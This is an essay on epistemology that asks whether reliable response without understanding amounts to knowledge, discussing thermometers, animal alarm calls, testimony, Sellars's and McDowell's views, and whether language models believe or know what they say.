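# Can reliable response without understanding be knowledge? The debate and its bearing on beliefs in machines

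## The cases, and what knowing, believing and understanding mean

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is, how people get it and how it differs from a correct guess. One of its older disputes concerns things that respond correctly to their surroundings but may understand nothing about them. Instruments and animals do this. Since about 2020, computer programs that answer questions in ordinary language have done it too, and they are a much more confusing example. Some philosophers think reliable correct response is most of what knowledge requires. Others think a knower must also understand what she claims and have reasons for it.

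Four cases show how knowing, believing and understanding differ. A thermometer hangs in a room at 20°C and shows 20°C. A bird feeding in a flock hears another bird's alarm call and flies off, without having seen the hawk. A tourist asks a passer-by where the cathedral is, hears that it is behind the market square, and believes her. Someone types the tourist's question into a language model, a program that generates text, and gets the same correct answer.

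All four involve reliable response: a disposition to react differently to different conditions, correctly most of the time, whatever the reactor grasps of them. Cool the room and the reading drops. Without the call the bird goes on feeding. If the passer-by had pointed towards the river, the tourist would have walked to the river. The language model gives one answer about the cathedral and another about the railway station, though its link with the town is a loose one, because it runs through text that people wrote before the program's training ended. If the cathedral burned down last night, the program will go on giving directions to it unless someone connects it to a source of news. (So will the passer-by, if she hasn't heard.)

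### Responding and carrying information

All of this can, in one sense, be described as carrying information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Communication* (2024) gives the usual definition, on which a signal carries information about a state if the two correlate statistically, so that the occurrence of one changes the probability of the other. An eagle alarm call carries information about eagles because an eagle is more likely to be nearby when an animal gives the call.

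That definition is easy to meet. Andrea Scarantino, a philosopher who works on animal signals, allows the correlation to be weak, for a biological reason. Fleeing from an absent eagle does a monkey little harm, but ignoring a real one may kill it, so natural selection can favour animals that call at many harmless things. If seven calls in ten are false alarms, a call may still carry information about eagles, as long as an eagle is more likely to be there when a monkey calls than when none does. But an animal that flees at every call will usually flee for nothing, so a signal can carry information about eagles without anything responding reliably to them.

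We can know that a signal carries information and that an animal responds to it reliably without knowing what goes on in the animal. Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler reported in 1980 that vervet monkeys give acoustically different calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and that hearers respond appropriately to each. A leopard call makes them more likely to run up into trees. After an eagle call, more of them look up and then run into bushes, and after a snake call they tend to look down and stand on two legs. They behave as if they had understood a word, but the observations fit two explanations. A hearer might think that a leopard is near and decide to climb, or the call might set off climbing much as a loud bang makes people duck. The theory of "functional reference", which takes vervet calls as its standard example, is deliberately neutral about the mental processes behind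 them. Armstrong, in *Communication before communicative intentions*, takes a middle view, on which vervet alarm calls are "minded communication" although no monkey need intend to communicate anything or recognise that another intends to. The same uncertainty applies to the bird in the flock.

### Believing

When epistemologists write about belief, they usually mean outright belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* describes this as closer to a commitment, or to being sure, than to mere high confidence. The tourist has an outright belief. He turns at the market square, tells his wife it isn't far, and would be puzzled to arrive at a car park. His belief also combines with his other beliefs, so if he thinks the cathedral closes at five, he walks faster. The thermometer's reading doesn't combine with anything else in the thermometer. Nobody can tell just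 by watching the bird fly off whether its state is a simple version of the tourist's or an elaborate version of the thermometer's.

The language model is a harder case still, because it produces the kind of sentence that expresses a belief when a person says it. If someone asks it whether there is time to get there before five, it will generally give a sensible answer to that too. Its answer looks like the tourist's, though what produces it may be quite different.

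Even a person can give a correct answer without believing it. In a case Colin Radford described in 1966, Albert is asked in a quiz on English history when Queen Elizabeth died. He thinks he doesn't know and is only guessing, but his answer, 1603, is right, and so are many of his other supposed guesses. Radford concludes that Albert knows the date, since he evidently learned it once and never forgot it, but doesn't believe it, since he takes his own answer for a guess. Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel found in 2013 that many ordinary speakers tend to judge such cases as Radford does. David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer reply that Albert has a tacit belief, one that he doesn't think amounts to knowledge. Another possible reply is that Albert doesn't know the date, because he has no justification for it from his own perspective.

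If Radford is right, a system could know things without believing them, so a language model might know things even if it has no beliefs. Most epistemologists are unpersuaded and still hold that knowledge requires belief.

### Knowing, and what justifies a belief

On the traditional analysis of knowledge, the tourist knows that the cathedral is behind the market square if and only if it is there, he believes that it is, and his belief is justified. The same three conditions apply to any other subject and proposition.

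The requirement of justification is meant to exclude beliefs that are true by luck. A man who feels sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does. Plato's Socrates makes the related point that if a lawyer uses sophistry to persuade jurors of something that happens to be true, they still don't know it.

In 1963 Edmund Gettier published an article that persuaded most epistemologists that the three conditions are not enough for knowledge. He gave two cases in which someone infers a true belief from a justified but false one. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara gave a simpler example around 770. Thirsty travellers mistake a mirage for water, walk over, and find water under a rock at that very spot. They had a reason to believe there was water there, but they were right only by luck. A thermometer can put someone in the same position. If it stuck at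 20°C last week and she reads it today, when the room happens to be at 20°C, her belief is true and she has an ordinary reason for it, but she doesn't know the temperature. Philosophers have since proposed many repairs to the analysis, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* finds no consensus that any of them succeeds.

Philosophers disagree just as deeply about what justification is, and this disagreement bears more directly on reliable response. Internalists hold that whether a belief is justified depends wholly on states internal to the subject. Some count only what she can find by introspection, while others count any of her intrinsic states. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman hold that believing something is justified if and only if that attitude best fits the subject's evidence, which they take to depend only on her internal mental states. Externalists hold that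 factors outside the subject can matter too. Among externalists, process reliabilists count a belief as justified if the process that formed it tends to produce a high proportion of true beliefs.

An internalist would judge the tourist's justification by the evidence he is aware of, which is that the woman answered at once, she seemed to know the place, and nothing looked odd. A reliabilist would ask how often people who believe directions of this sort end up with true beliefs, whether or not the tourist knows how often. If half the people on the street were sending tourists the wrong way as a joke, and he happened to ask an honest one, the internalist would consider him as justified as before, since he has noticed nothing, but on the reliabilist's view he may well not be justified.

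Having a good reason also differs from believing something because of it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ingrid ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, but a black cat crossing the street convinces her that it is. She has sufficient reason for her belief but doesn't base it on that reason, and knowledge seems to need the right basis. The same issue arises for any program that can list excellent reasons for its answers, since it may or may not have produced the answers because of those reasons.

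On an externalist view, if the bird has beliefs, they can count as knowledge even if it can't tell why they are reliable. This doesn't mean that a thermometer knows the temperature. A reliabilist who holds that knowledge requires belief will say that the thermometer fails that condition, however accurate it is.

There may be a looser sense of "know" that doesn't even require justification. John Hawthorne points out that someone who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria seems to want the number who answer "Vienna", whatever their grounds. A language model would pass that test easily. But the loose sense still requires a true belief, and while everyone assumes that a student's answer expresses one, it is disputed whether a language model's answer does.

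### Understanding, and knowing how

"Understanding" covers two different achievements, and arguments about machines often switch between them. One is understanding an utterance, as the tourist does when he grasps what the passer-by tells him. *Understanding Our Entitlements*, a discussion of the philosopher Tyler Burge's account of testimony, argues that this takes more than grasping the sentence's meaning. Because utterances are intentional, the hearer must also grasp the particular speaker's use of the sentence. Burge adds that a competent hearer normally does this immediately, without having to work it out.

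Explanatory understanding is a grasp of why things are as they are in some subject. The tourist has no idea why the builders chose the cathedral's site, but he doesn't need that understanding to know where the cathedral is. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare a program that merely reproduces its training text to a student who finds a test's answer key online and copies it without any deeper understanding. Such a student may well understand every sentence she copies. So the claim that a language model doesn't understand chemistry needs different evidence from the claim that it doesn't understand the question someone typed.

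Understanding an utterance isn't enough for knowing that it is true, because speakers lie and make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) asks under what conditions, if any, a speaker's word alone justifies the hearer's belief. Understanding may not even be necessary. The bird gets something useful out of the alarm call, and we needn't suppose that it grasps what the caller meant.

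Knowing how to do something seems different from knowing that something is the case. Someone who lives in the town may know how to get to the cathedral, and walk there every day thinking about other things, without being able to give a stranger usable directions. The tourist knows that it is behind the market square and may still get lost. Philosophers disagree about how the two are related, and Jason Stanley prominently defends the view that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. If they are distinct, one can grant that the bird knows how to escape, or that a language model knows how to write a sonnet, and leave open whether either knows that anything is the case. If Stanley is right, granting this leaves much less open, because knowing how to do something already involves knowing that something is the case.

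### What a language model does when it answers

A language model is an artificial neural network, a web of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), training begins with a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. For each position in a passage, the network computes the probability of each possible next token given the tokens before it, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The resulting network continues text well but doesn't reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further, first on examples of prompts with suitable responses and then on people's rankings of responses, which favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. When someone asks where the cathedral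 is, the network turns each token of the question into a list of numbers, revises these lists layer by layer in light of the surrounding tokens, and uses the result to compute probabilities for the next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers. The numbers the network computes as it processes text are its internal activations, which researchers can read and alter. The most advanced models are also trained to write out apparent reasoning, a "chain of thought", before they answer.

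Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference from this description to the conclusion that the program only predicts tokens and therefore can't reason or believe. Anyone who draws that conclusion ignores the later training and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does. An evolutionary biologist would make a similar mistake if she said that all birds do is reproduce.

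The opposite inference, that a machine has a mind because it answers well, is no safer. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a huge store of possible exchanges. Few philosophers would call it intelligent. Actual language models are not Blockheads, since they can memorise only a limited amount and have been shown to produce text that is not in their training data. But they do memorise some passages word for word, and a sentence placing the cathedral behind the market square may have been in the training text. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what a system gets right on a task, from the competence that may or may not underlie it. The correct answer about the cathedral is performance, and it gives some evidence of competence, though further tests could overturn that evidence.

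The main positions divide on two remaining questions. The first is whether reliable response suffices for knowledge. Reliabilists think it can if the response is a true belief, while Wilfrid Sellars and John McDowell think a knower must have a standing in what Sellars called the space of reasons, the network of justifications within which people support, challenge and withdraw claims. The second is what must be true of a system for it to have beliefs at all. Interpretationists ask only whether treating the system as a rational believer predicts its behaviour well, while representationalists look for inner states that carry content and guide what it does.

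## Sellars and McDowell: knowing requires the capacity to respond to reasons

The phrase "space of reasons" comes from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. In *Does Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, the eighth part of his long essay "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind", Sellars (1956) argues that nobody could know that something is green and know nothing else. He agrees that people know the colours of things without inference, and that other claims about the world rest on observations of this sort. But he rejects a view that empiricists had long found natural, on which a person can know some facts simply by noticing them, even if she knows nothing else, and all her other claims about the world are ultimately judged against those facts. He calls this view a form of the "Myth of the Given".

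### Two conditions on "This is green"

Suppose someone looks at a jumper and says "This is green". On one proposal, her remark expresses knowledge because she has acquired a tendency to say those words when, and only when, she is looking at something green in standard conditions. Sellars likens this to a "thermometer view" that the philosopher H. H. Price had criticised, and says it is inadequate as it stands. He accepts that knowledge requires the tendency and asks what else it requires.

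His first condition is that the report must have authority, meaning that one can infer from it that something green is there. A well-trained parrot can meet this condition. Suppose it says "green" whenever it sees something green in daylight, and at no other time. If a visitor comes in wearing a green coat, the parrot's owner can tell from the next room that something green is there.

Sellars's second condition, which he calls "the decisive one", is that the reporter must recognise the authority of her own report. She has to know that her saying "This is green" in conditions like these is a reliable sign of something green. To know that, she needs the concept of green, some idea of what it is to say that a thing is green, and some idea of which conditions are good for telling colours by looking. The parrot has none of this. If its owner puts a coloured bulb in the lamp, the parrot may start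 squawking at the wrong things, and nothing it knows could lead it to stop. A person in the same room may take the jumper to the window to check its colour in daylight.

Sellars admits that this is a steep hurdle, but he refuses to lower it by requiring only a practised skill in reporting colours. The observer must also know a general fact, that one thing is a reliable symptom of another.

This looks circular. Seemingly, someone could learn that her colour reports are reliable only by observing many times that things were green when she called them green, and each of those observations would be knowledge only if she already knew that her reports were reliable. Sellars replies that Jones, his imaginary observer, must now be able to cite those earlier occasions, and so must now know that the things were green, but needn't have known it at the time. As a small child, Jones said "green" at green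 things out of habit, much as the parrot does, and what he said only resembled a report. The reply stops the regress, but it requires an odd kind of memory, in which someone remembers a fact that he didn't know at the time.

Sellars introduces the phrase "the logical space of reasons" in answering this charge. To say that someone knows something, he writes, is to place her state in that space, the space "of justifying and being able to justify what one says", and not to describe the state empirically. Earlier in the essay he calls it "a radical mistake" to think that anyone could analyse facts about knowledge without remainder into other facts, such as facts about behaviour. So even all the facts about when the parrot squawks would not amount to its knowing anything about colours.

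John McDowell, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh who has drawn extensively on this idea, puts it more plainly in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons* (2018). To know that something is so, he says, is to be in a position to state it with a certain sort of entitlement, though the knower needn't actually state it. McDowell also thinks Sellars's wording is unfortunate, because whether someone knows something is a matter of fact, which people often find out by experience.

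McDowell argues on Sellars's behalf that one piece of knowledge can rest on another without being inferred from it. Sellars's observer doesn't have to reason that she is inclined to say the jumper is green, that she is usually right about these things, and that it is therefore green. If she did, her knowledge would be inferential. Knowing colours by sight presupposes knowing something about light. If somebody challenges her, she can say "This is a good light for telling colours", which helps to show that she is entitled to her claim, though she never used it as a premise. Her own reliability supports her claim in the same way. (Robert Brandom thinks she needn't be able to cite her reliability at all, as long as somebody else can.) Unlike Sellars, McDowell sees no need for her to have inductive evidence that she is reliable, and without that demand there is no regress to stop.

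### McDowell's argument in "Knowledge and the Internal"

So for Sellars, a knower needs reasons that she could give. His two conditions leave open how good those reasons must be and whether they depend at all on the world outside her. McDowell addresses both questions in "Knowledge and the Internal" (1995).

The argument starts from illusion. *Knowledge and the Social Articulation of the Space of Reasons* (Brandom, 1995), a reply to McDowell in the same journal issue, gives an example. You are standing in a dark room and seem to see a candle ten feet in front of you, but there is a mirror five feet away and no candle behind it. Another room has a real candle and no mirror, and looks exactly the same from where you stand. One might reason that your best reason for believing in the candle in the room with the mirror is that there seems to be one, and that your reason in the other room can't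 be any better because you can't tell the rooms apart. It would follow that in both rooms your reasons go no further than how things seem to you.

McDowell calls the result an "interiorization of the space of reasons". We come to think that we should be able to get our reasons into perfect order on our own, "without needing the world to do us any favors". It is then hard to explain how such reasons could give anyone knowledge of a candle. *McDowell and reason externalism*, a set of teaching notes on the article, describes the possible responses. A sceptic says that reasons couldn't give us such knowledge. An optimist hopes for some risk-free method of getting from appearances to the world, which McDowell finds implausible. A full-blown reliabilist says that knowledge never had anything to do with reasons.

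Many philosophers take a middle course that McDowell calls the hybrid view, and he spends most of the article arguing against it. On this view, you know that there is a candle if you supply good reasons, in the confined sense, for believing so and there also happens to be one. This fits naturally with the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief, with justification internal to the believer and truth dependent on the world outside.

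McDowell first objects that if reason has authority only over matters the world can't affect, it can't establish that any method is reliable. Whether a method tends to produce true beliefs depends on the world. Trusting your eyes, for example, works much better in a house without mirrors. Since good reasoning is supposed to lead people to reliable methods, it then becomes unclear what reasoning is for. A defender of the hybrid view might let reliability back into the space of reasons and leave only truth outside. Brandom argues that this is no more stable, because a reliable method just is one that is likely to lead to truths. His argument seems too quick, because a good weather forecast is likely to be right but may still be wrong. Someone can consistently hold that reasons settle how likely the forecast is to be right, while the weather settles whether it is right.

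The other complaint concerns luck. Everyone in this debate agrees that knowing is more than happening to be right. But on the hybrid view you have the same reasons in both rooms, and the only difference is that one room contains a candle. As far as your reasons go, the candle's presence is luck. McDowell asks "how can the unconnected obtaining of the fact have any intelligible bearing" on the position that your reasons put you in.

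The force of this argument depends on the word "unconnected". If your reasons make it very probable that there is a candle, then the candle is connected with them, and a true belief backed by strong reasons doesn't look like an accident. McDowell wants a tighter connection than probability. Gettier's cases suggest that he is right to want one, though they don't show that it has to be the one he proposes.

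McDowell proposes giving up the assumption that your reasons must be the same in both rooms. In the room with the real candle, your reason for believing that there is a candle is that you see one. You couldn't see it if it weren't there, so this reason guarantees that your belief is true. In the room with the mirror, you only seem to see a candle, and your reason is worse, although you can't tell. This kind of view is called disjunctivism. It holds that when things look a certain way to someone, either she sees that they are so or she merely seems to. You still need luck to have the good reason, because you might have been in the other room, but once you have that reason you need no more luck. McDowell's "Knowledge by Hearsay" extends the idea to being told things.

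This makes him hard to classify. He is an internalist in that he requires a knower to be aware of what entitles her to her claim. Yet her entitlement can depend on a fact about a candle, which isn't internal to her in any ordinary sense.

Another worry is that McDowell has only moved the luck from one place to another. *Is knowledge like putting* (2011), a blog post about his later work, presses this worry, and McDowell discusses a version of it in his 2011 book *Perception as a Capacity for Knowledge*. He compares seeing with golf. Even the best golfers miss some eight-foot putts, but nobody concludes that they don't really sink the ones that go in. In the same way, he says, a capacity to see how things are can fail on some occasions and give you conclusive reasons on others. Someone may object that you never know which kind of occasion you are on. McDowell grants that when you are fooled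 you don't know it, but replies that this doesn't show anything about what you know when you aren't fooled.

That is logically correct. A dreaming man may not know that he is dreaming, but it doesn't follow that you don't know you are awake. The blog post accepts that perception is fallible but finds the comparison with golf unconvincing. The putts a golfer might have missed don't cast doubt on the one she sank, whereas the mirrors that might have been in the room do seem to cast doubt on whether you know about the candle. McDowell has shown that the sceptic's inference fails, but not that you know. For that he reasonably relies on the ordinary conviction that people often see what is in front of them, but reliabilists rely on it too.

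### The remark about thermometers

McDowell says very little about full-blown reliabilism in the 1995 article. He comments that, on such a view, the fact that nobody credits "properly functioning thermometers" with knowledge is "at most a matter of superficial idiom".

Here McDowell is pointing to what he takes to be an unwelcome consequence of someone else's position, not claiming that thermometers know things. If knowledge required only correct response, a working thermometer would have it, and only our habits of speech would make it odd to say so. According to *McDowell and reason externalism*, he is writing for people who already feel that knowledge has to do with having reasons and who have settled for the hybrid view. His article offers no argument meant to change a convinced reliabilist's mind.

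She might also think the remark unfair, since a reliabilist who requires belief can deny that a thermometer knows anything. Brandom concedes that the remark could seem "a bit cavalier" but defends it by arguing that thermometers and parrots lack beliefs because they don't understand what they are "saying". Understanding a claim, he argues, involves being able to tell what follows from it and what would be evidence for it. If he is right, a reliabilist who requires belief is already appealing to the space of reasons.

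This defence works only if its account of belief is right. Someone who thinks that a dog has beliefs but no idea what would be evidence for them can still deny that thermometers have knowledge, without relying on Sellars. So the remark is fair to people who think that only reliability matters. Against reliabilists who also require belief, it needs a further argument about what believing is, which McDowell's article doesn't supply.

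### Conceptual capacities and second nature

McDowell had already tried to explain, in his book *Mind and World* (1994), how something a person sees can be a reason for her to believe anything. Light from the candle also falls on the wall behind her without giving the wall a reason to believe anything. Tumulty (2008), in *Diminished Rationality and the Space of Reasons*, describes the difficulty as a forced choice between two bad options. One is the Myth of the Given, on which the senses deliver something wholly unlike a thought that is somehow supposed to justify thoughts. The other is a form of coherentism on which our beliefs are constrained only by one another.

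McDowell's solution is that experience already draws on our conceptual capacities. When you look at the table, you see that there is a candle on it, rather than first receiving a patch of yellow and then interpreting it as a candle. Unlike what you judge, what you see isn't up to you, so experience can constrain your thinking from outside. It can also give you reasons, because what you see is something you can think and judge to be so. But a creature has conceptual capacities in this sense only if it can also use them actively, in making up its mind.

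Making up one's mind involves self-criticism, which McDowell describes as stepping back. A circumstance inclines you in a certain direction, and you ask whether you should go that way. For example, you seem to see a candle, but somebody has warned you about mirrors, so you walk round the room before deciding whether the candle is there. McDowell thinks that only creatures with language can step back like this, because being able to say how things are lets them consider whether a circumstance really is a reason. Someone who can do so responds to reasons "as such", which is what McDowell means by being in the space of reasons in the strict sense.

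All this could make reason look like something from outside nature. McDowell answers with the idea of second nature, which he takes from Aristotle. A person's second nature consists of the capacities she isn't born with but acquires through a normal upbringing. The central part of that upbringing is learning to talk. A child who learns a language also inherits a long tradition of views about what is a reason for what. She learns that smoke is a sign of fire, and that wanting something to be true is no reason to believe it. Children are born able to learn a language, so becoming rational is as natural for them as learning to walk.

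McDowell gives no account of how this capacity evolved. He regards that as a good question, but doesn't think his view depends on the answer. Tumulty suggests that he shouldn't say much more, because people who ask for detail may really be asking him to build reason out of parts that have nothing to do with reasons, and he thinks nobody can do that. But without some account of when a child begins to respond to reasons as such, it is hard to say whether any unfamiliar speaker, including a language model, has begun to do so.

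### What McDowell grants to animals

In *Mind and World* McDowell reserves the word "experience" for rational animals, but he doesn't think of a dog as an elaborate instrument. In replies to critics that Tumulty quotes, he says he "would not dream" of suggesting that a dog doesn't see objects. On his view, other animals perceive predators and prey and have "responsiveness to objective reality", and we can make sense of a creature's "being on to things" without the space of reasons. By denying them experience he means only that their perception doesn't solve the philosophical problem of how thought can be free and still answer to the world. That problem doesn't arise for them because they don't have that kind of freedom.

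McDowell goes further in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons* and sees no need to deny that animals have knowledge, even though they aren't in the space of reasons in the strict sense. When an animal runs from a predator, the danger is a reason to run, and the animal responds to it. But it doesn't respond to it as a reason, since it can't ask whether it ought to run. McDowell still thinks we can speak literally of an animal's beliefs, desires and knowledge. He disagrees with Descartes, who thought of animals as automata, and with philosophers nearer to Sellars who treat such talk as a courtesy.

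He also corrects *Mind and World*, where he contrasted explanation by reasons with explanation by laws of nature, as in mechanics, and wrote as if there were no other kind. On that scheme, a frightened bird's flight would have to be explained in the same way as a stone's fall. He now says that explanation by reasons is unlike every other kind, but that the other kinds needn't have much in common. He can therefore say that the bird flees because it is aware of danger, an explanation that doesn't apply to the stone.

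### Does the view ask too much?

Tyler Burge thinks Sellars's view is too demanding even for ordinary adults. On Burge's account, perception can warrant a belief even if the believer couldn't fully explain how, even after reflection, and the warrant need not guarantee that the belief is true. If she had to be aware of such a warrant and able to defend it, she would need to argue that her perceptual state is generally trustworthy, that certain conditions would undermine it, and that none of them holds now. Most people have never thought in these terms, and it seems absurd to require this of them before they can know that the kettle is on.

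McDowell has two replies, which *Is knowledge like putting* quotes at length. The first is that a person can have a justification ready without having reasoned her way to her belief. When he sees his neighbour's car in the drive, he knows at once, without inference, that the neighbour is at home. But he also knows that his belief rests on the car, and can say so if asked. The second is that Burge's complicated argument is necessary only if perceptual warrant doesn't guarantee truth. If seeing that the kettle is on guarantees that it is, the believer can explain how she knows much more simply, by saying that she sees it.

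The point about the neighbour's car shows convincingly that Sellars's knower needn't reason every time she opens her eyes. The simpler answer is also attractive, since a five-year-old can give it, but it depends entirely on McDowell's claim that seeing supplies a reason that can't be wrong. Anyone who agrees with Burge that perception supplies strong but fallible support will think the original complaint still stands.

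Younger children are a harder case for the view. Brandom imagines a child of twenty months who toddles into the living room and says "The house is on fire". Brandom argues that the child isn't claiming that the house is on fire, because he has no idea what follows from it or what would be evidence for it. His seven-year-old sister knows that the family is in danger and should leave, so when she says the same words she is making a claim. This is plausible about that sentence, but less plausible about what the toddler knows in general. If the toddler watches his father put the biscuits in the cupboard and heads for it as soon as his father goes out, most people would say that he knows where the biscuits are.

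McDowell can agree with them. His remarks about creatures without language apply to infants as well as animals, so he can allow that the toddler knows about the biscuits. He can add that the child's knowledge will change its character as he learns to give and weigh reasons. The objection that McDowell denies knowledge to animals and small children is therefore mistaken, at least about his considered view.

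But the reply weakens the thesis. If the toddler can know where the biscuits are without any standing in the space of reasons, then knowledge as such doesn't require that standing, and Sellars's requirement holds only for people who can talk. A reliabilist could accept this and say that the toddler and his father know where the biscuits are in exactly the same sense. She could add that the father's ability to defend what he knows is useful but not part of knowing it. McDowell would disagree, because he thinks that acquiring language transforms perception rather than just adding to it. He argues in *Mind and World* that experience couldn't otherwise give us reasons, but that argument is unlikely to persuade someone who doesn't think that knowledge depends on reasons. So McDowell can give a sensible account of toddlers, but he hasn't shown the reliabilist that the toddler and his father have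 different kinds of knowledge.

Tumulty raises a harder case for McDowell: human beings who reach biological maturity without ever acquiring language. Philosophers who tie experience to language usually explain what they would allow to animals and infants, she observes, but they seldom mention these people. Tumulty argues that McDowell can't give an adult with a severe cognitive impairment a place in the space of reasons just because the adult shares a home, meals and routines with people who talk. He requires a capacity for judgement, which a shared life doesn't provide. He could still say that this woman is aware of things around her and knows her brother has come home, but he would have to describe her perception in the terms he uses for animals. Most of us think of it as human experience, and a theory that requires us to give that up needs better support than one that doesn't.

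### The thermometer and the bird

For McDowell, the thermometer isn't even a borderline case of knowing. It meets Sellars's first condition, since anyone can infer from its reading how warm the room is. But it isn't aware of anything, it has no purposes, and there is nothing it would make sense for it to do about the cold. The person who reads it can come to know the temperature, provided she has some idea of what a thermometer is and when to trust one. Unlike the thermometer, the parrot is an animal and may know a good deal about its cage and its owner, but when it says "green" it doesn't express knowledge that anything is green.

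The bird that flies off at an alarm call can't ask whether the call is good evidence of a hawk, so it has no standing in the space of reasons. It may still know that it is in danger, in the sense of "know" that McDowell allows for animals, if the call makes it aware of danger. Its flight then makes sense in the way he describes. If the call merely triggers its flight, the bird has no awareness of danger that could count as knowledge, and in that respect it is closer to the thermometer.

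## McDowell on testimony: gaining knowledge by understanding what one is told

McDowell holds that a hearer can come to know something simply by understanding a person who knows it and says so, provided he has no good reason to doubt her. "Meaning, Communication, and Knowledge" (1980) asks what happens when one person tells another something, and uses the example of a bird that takes off because another bird called. "Knowledge by Hearsay" (1993) uses the example of a tourist who turns at the market square because a passer-by told him to. Both the bird and the tourist rely, without checking, on another creature that was better placed.

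### Why the tourist's evidence isn't enough

Suppose a tourist asks a passer-by where the cathedral is, and the passer-by, who knows the town, answers correctly. McDowell assumes, as almost anyone would, that the tourist now knows where the cathedral is. He asks what makes the tourist's belief knowledge.

A natural answer is that the tourist has a good argument. The woman said the cathedral is behind the market square, she seemed honest and familiar with the town, and people like that usually tell strangers the truth. So the cathedral is very probably behind the market square.

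McDowell thinks this argument is too weak. The tourist met the woman a minute ago and knows hardly anything about her. Even if he had watched her direct three other visitors correctly, she might have decided to trick him as a joke. Faulkner (1998) quotes McDowell's reason in *Conspiracies and Lyes*: "it is always possible for a human being to act capriciously". More evidence about the woman makes a joke less likely but never rules it out.

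McDowell thinks the tourist's argument would have to rule this out because of a principle he finds obviously correct. If someone's claim to know something consists in her having an argument for it, the argument must not leave open the possibility that she is wrong. He illustrates this with a roulette wheel on which red is far more likely than white. Before the spin, you know only that the ball will probably land on red, because for all you know it will land on white. The tourist's argument also leaves open the possibility that he is wrong, so if his knowledge consisted in his having that argument, he wouldn't know where the cathedral is. Since the tourist does know, McDowell concludes that his knowledge consists in something else.

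Someone who thinks that fallible reasons can give knowledge will object to the comparison with roulette. They can agree that you don't know the ball will land on red, but say this is because the odds have no connection with where this particular ball will stop. The woman's answer is connected with the cathedral, because she has seen it, remembers where it is, and answered from that memory.

This is a good objection, and the roulette example alone doesn't answer it. McDowell's second example does better. George H. W. Bush was President when McDowell wrote the article, and McDowell takes it that people knew this between one news bulletin and the next, even though Presidents sometimes die suddenly. A person's memory of the last bulletin supported only the conclusion that Bush had been President then. Nothing that happened since could have affected that memory, so the objector can't say that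 the person's evidence came from Bush's being President now. The objector will probably fall back on the fact that Presidents seldom die in office, which is a fact about odds. McDowell concludes that if we confine people's reasons to evidence that falls short of the facts, we lose a great deal of ordinary knowledge piece by piece. That seems right if odds are never enough for knowledge. A determined fallibilist will say that they sometimes are, but must then explain why they aren't enough in the roulette case.

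### Doxastic responsibility

The tourist still shouldn't believe just anyone. If the woman had been giggling while a friend filmed him, he should have asked somebody else, and believing her wouldn't have given him knowledge even if her directions were right. McDowell calls this requirement doxastic responsibility, or responsibility in what one believes. A responsible hearer would react to signs that the speaker is lying or doesn't know what she is talking about, though he needn't go looking for them.

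McDowell's example is the boy who cried wolf. After a long series of false alarms, the villagers can't learn from the boy that there is a wolf, even on the day he sees one and says so, because it would be irresponsible to take his word for it. Michael Welbourne shares McDowell's general approach, but on his theory, as Faulkner reads it, a hearer gains knowledge simply by believing a speaker who knows, so a villager who foolishly believed the boy that day would know that there was a wolf. McDowell's verdict is easier to accept, since the same villager would have believed all the false alarms too.

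What counts as irresponsible depends on the fact in question. McDowell imagines someone who has missed the British news for a long time. When she tunes in again and finds no trace of national mourning, she may reasonably conclude that Churchill is still alive. She couldn't reason this way about a retired dentist, whose death wouldn't cause national mourning. It also depends on what is at stake. A child at school knows how the furniture is arranged in the living room at home. But if something very important to her depended on the arrangement, vouching for it might be irresponsible, because she knows that parents sometimes move furniture. A tourist looking for a hospital should presumably be more careful than one looking for a cathedral.

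Being responsible isn't enough for knowledge, however. Imagine a second tourist, just as responsible, who asks an equally plausible man and gets false directions as a joke. Only the first tourist knows where the cathedral is. McDowell accepts that luck makes the difference here, as it does between the room with the candle and the room with the mirror. Being responsible lets a listener take an opportunity to learn something, but someone else has to provide it.

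The requirement does demand some sophistication. A hearer has to respond to considerations whose relevance he can appreciate because he understands how people learn from one another. He needs the idea of a person speaking her mind, for example. McDowell also grants that nobody gains knowledge from testimony without some reason to believe what he hears, but he thinks a very slight reason is enough. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke had described an isolated archaeological relic bearing a single intelligible sentence, and thought that a reader would have no argument for believing the sentence. McDowell replies that the reader does have an argument, though a poor one, based on what we know civilisations generally do with inscriptions. His point is that if so slight a reason can satisfy the requirement, satisfying it can't be what turns a belief into knowledge.

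### Hearing a fact from someone

McDowell's own explanation is that the tourist has heard from the woman that the cathedral is behind the market square. McDowell uses "heard from her that" the way people use "saw that", so nobody can hear from someone that the cathedral is behind the square if it isn't. Like the person who sees the real candle, the tourist has a reason that guarantees that his belief is true, while the man who believes the joker has no such reason.

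McDowell writes that a knower who says what she knows "puts it into the public domain", where people who understand her can pick it up. He adds in a note that the knowledge only *may become available* to the hearer, because an excessively cautious person can pass up the chance. Dewhurst (2014) goes further in *Knowledge through Communication*, arguing that properly understanding an assertion is already coming to know that it is true. On this view, if a friend tells someone that the bees under the roof are swarming, the hearer needs no further step from understanding the friend to knowing about the bees. McDowell's weaker claim is more plausible. A nervous tourist may perfectly understand a woman's directions and still not believe them until he has bought a map. Dewhurst would have to deny that the tourist has properly understood her.

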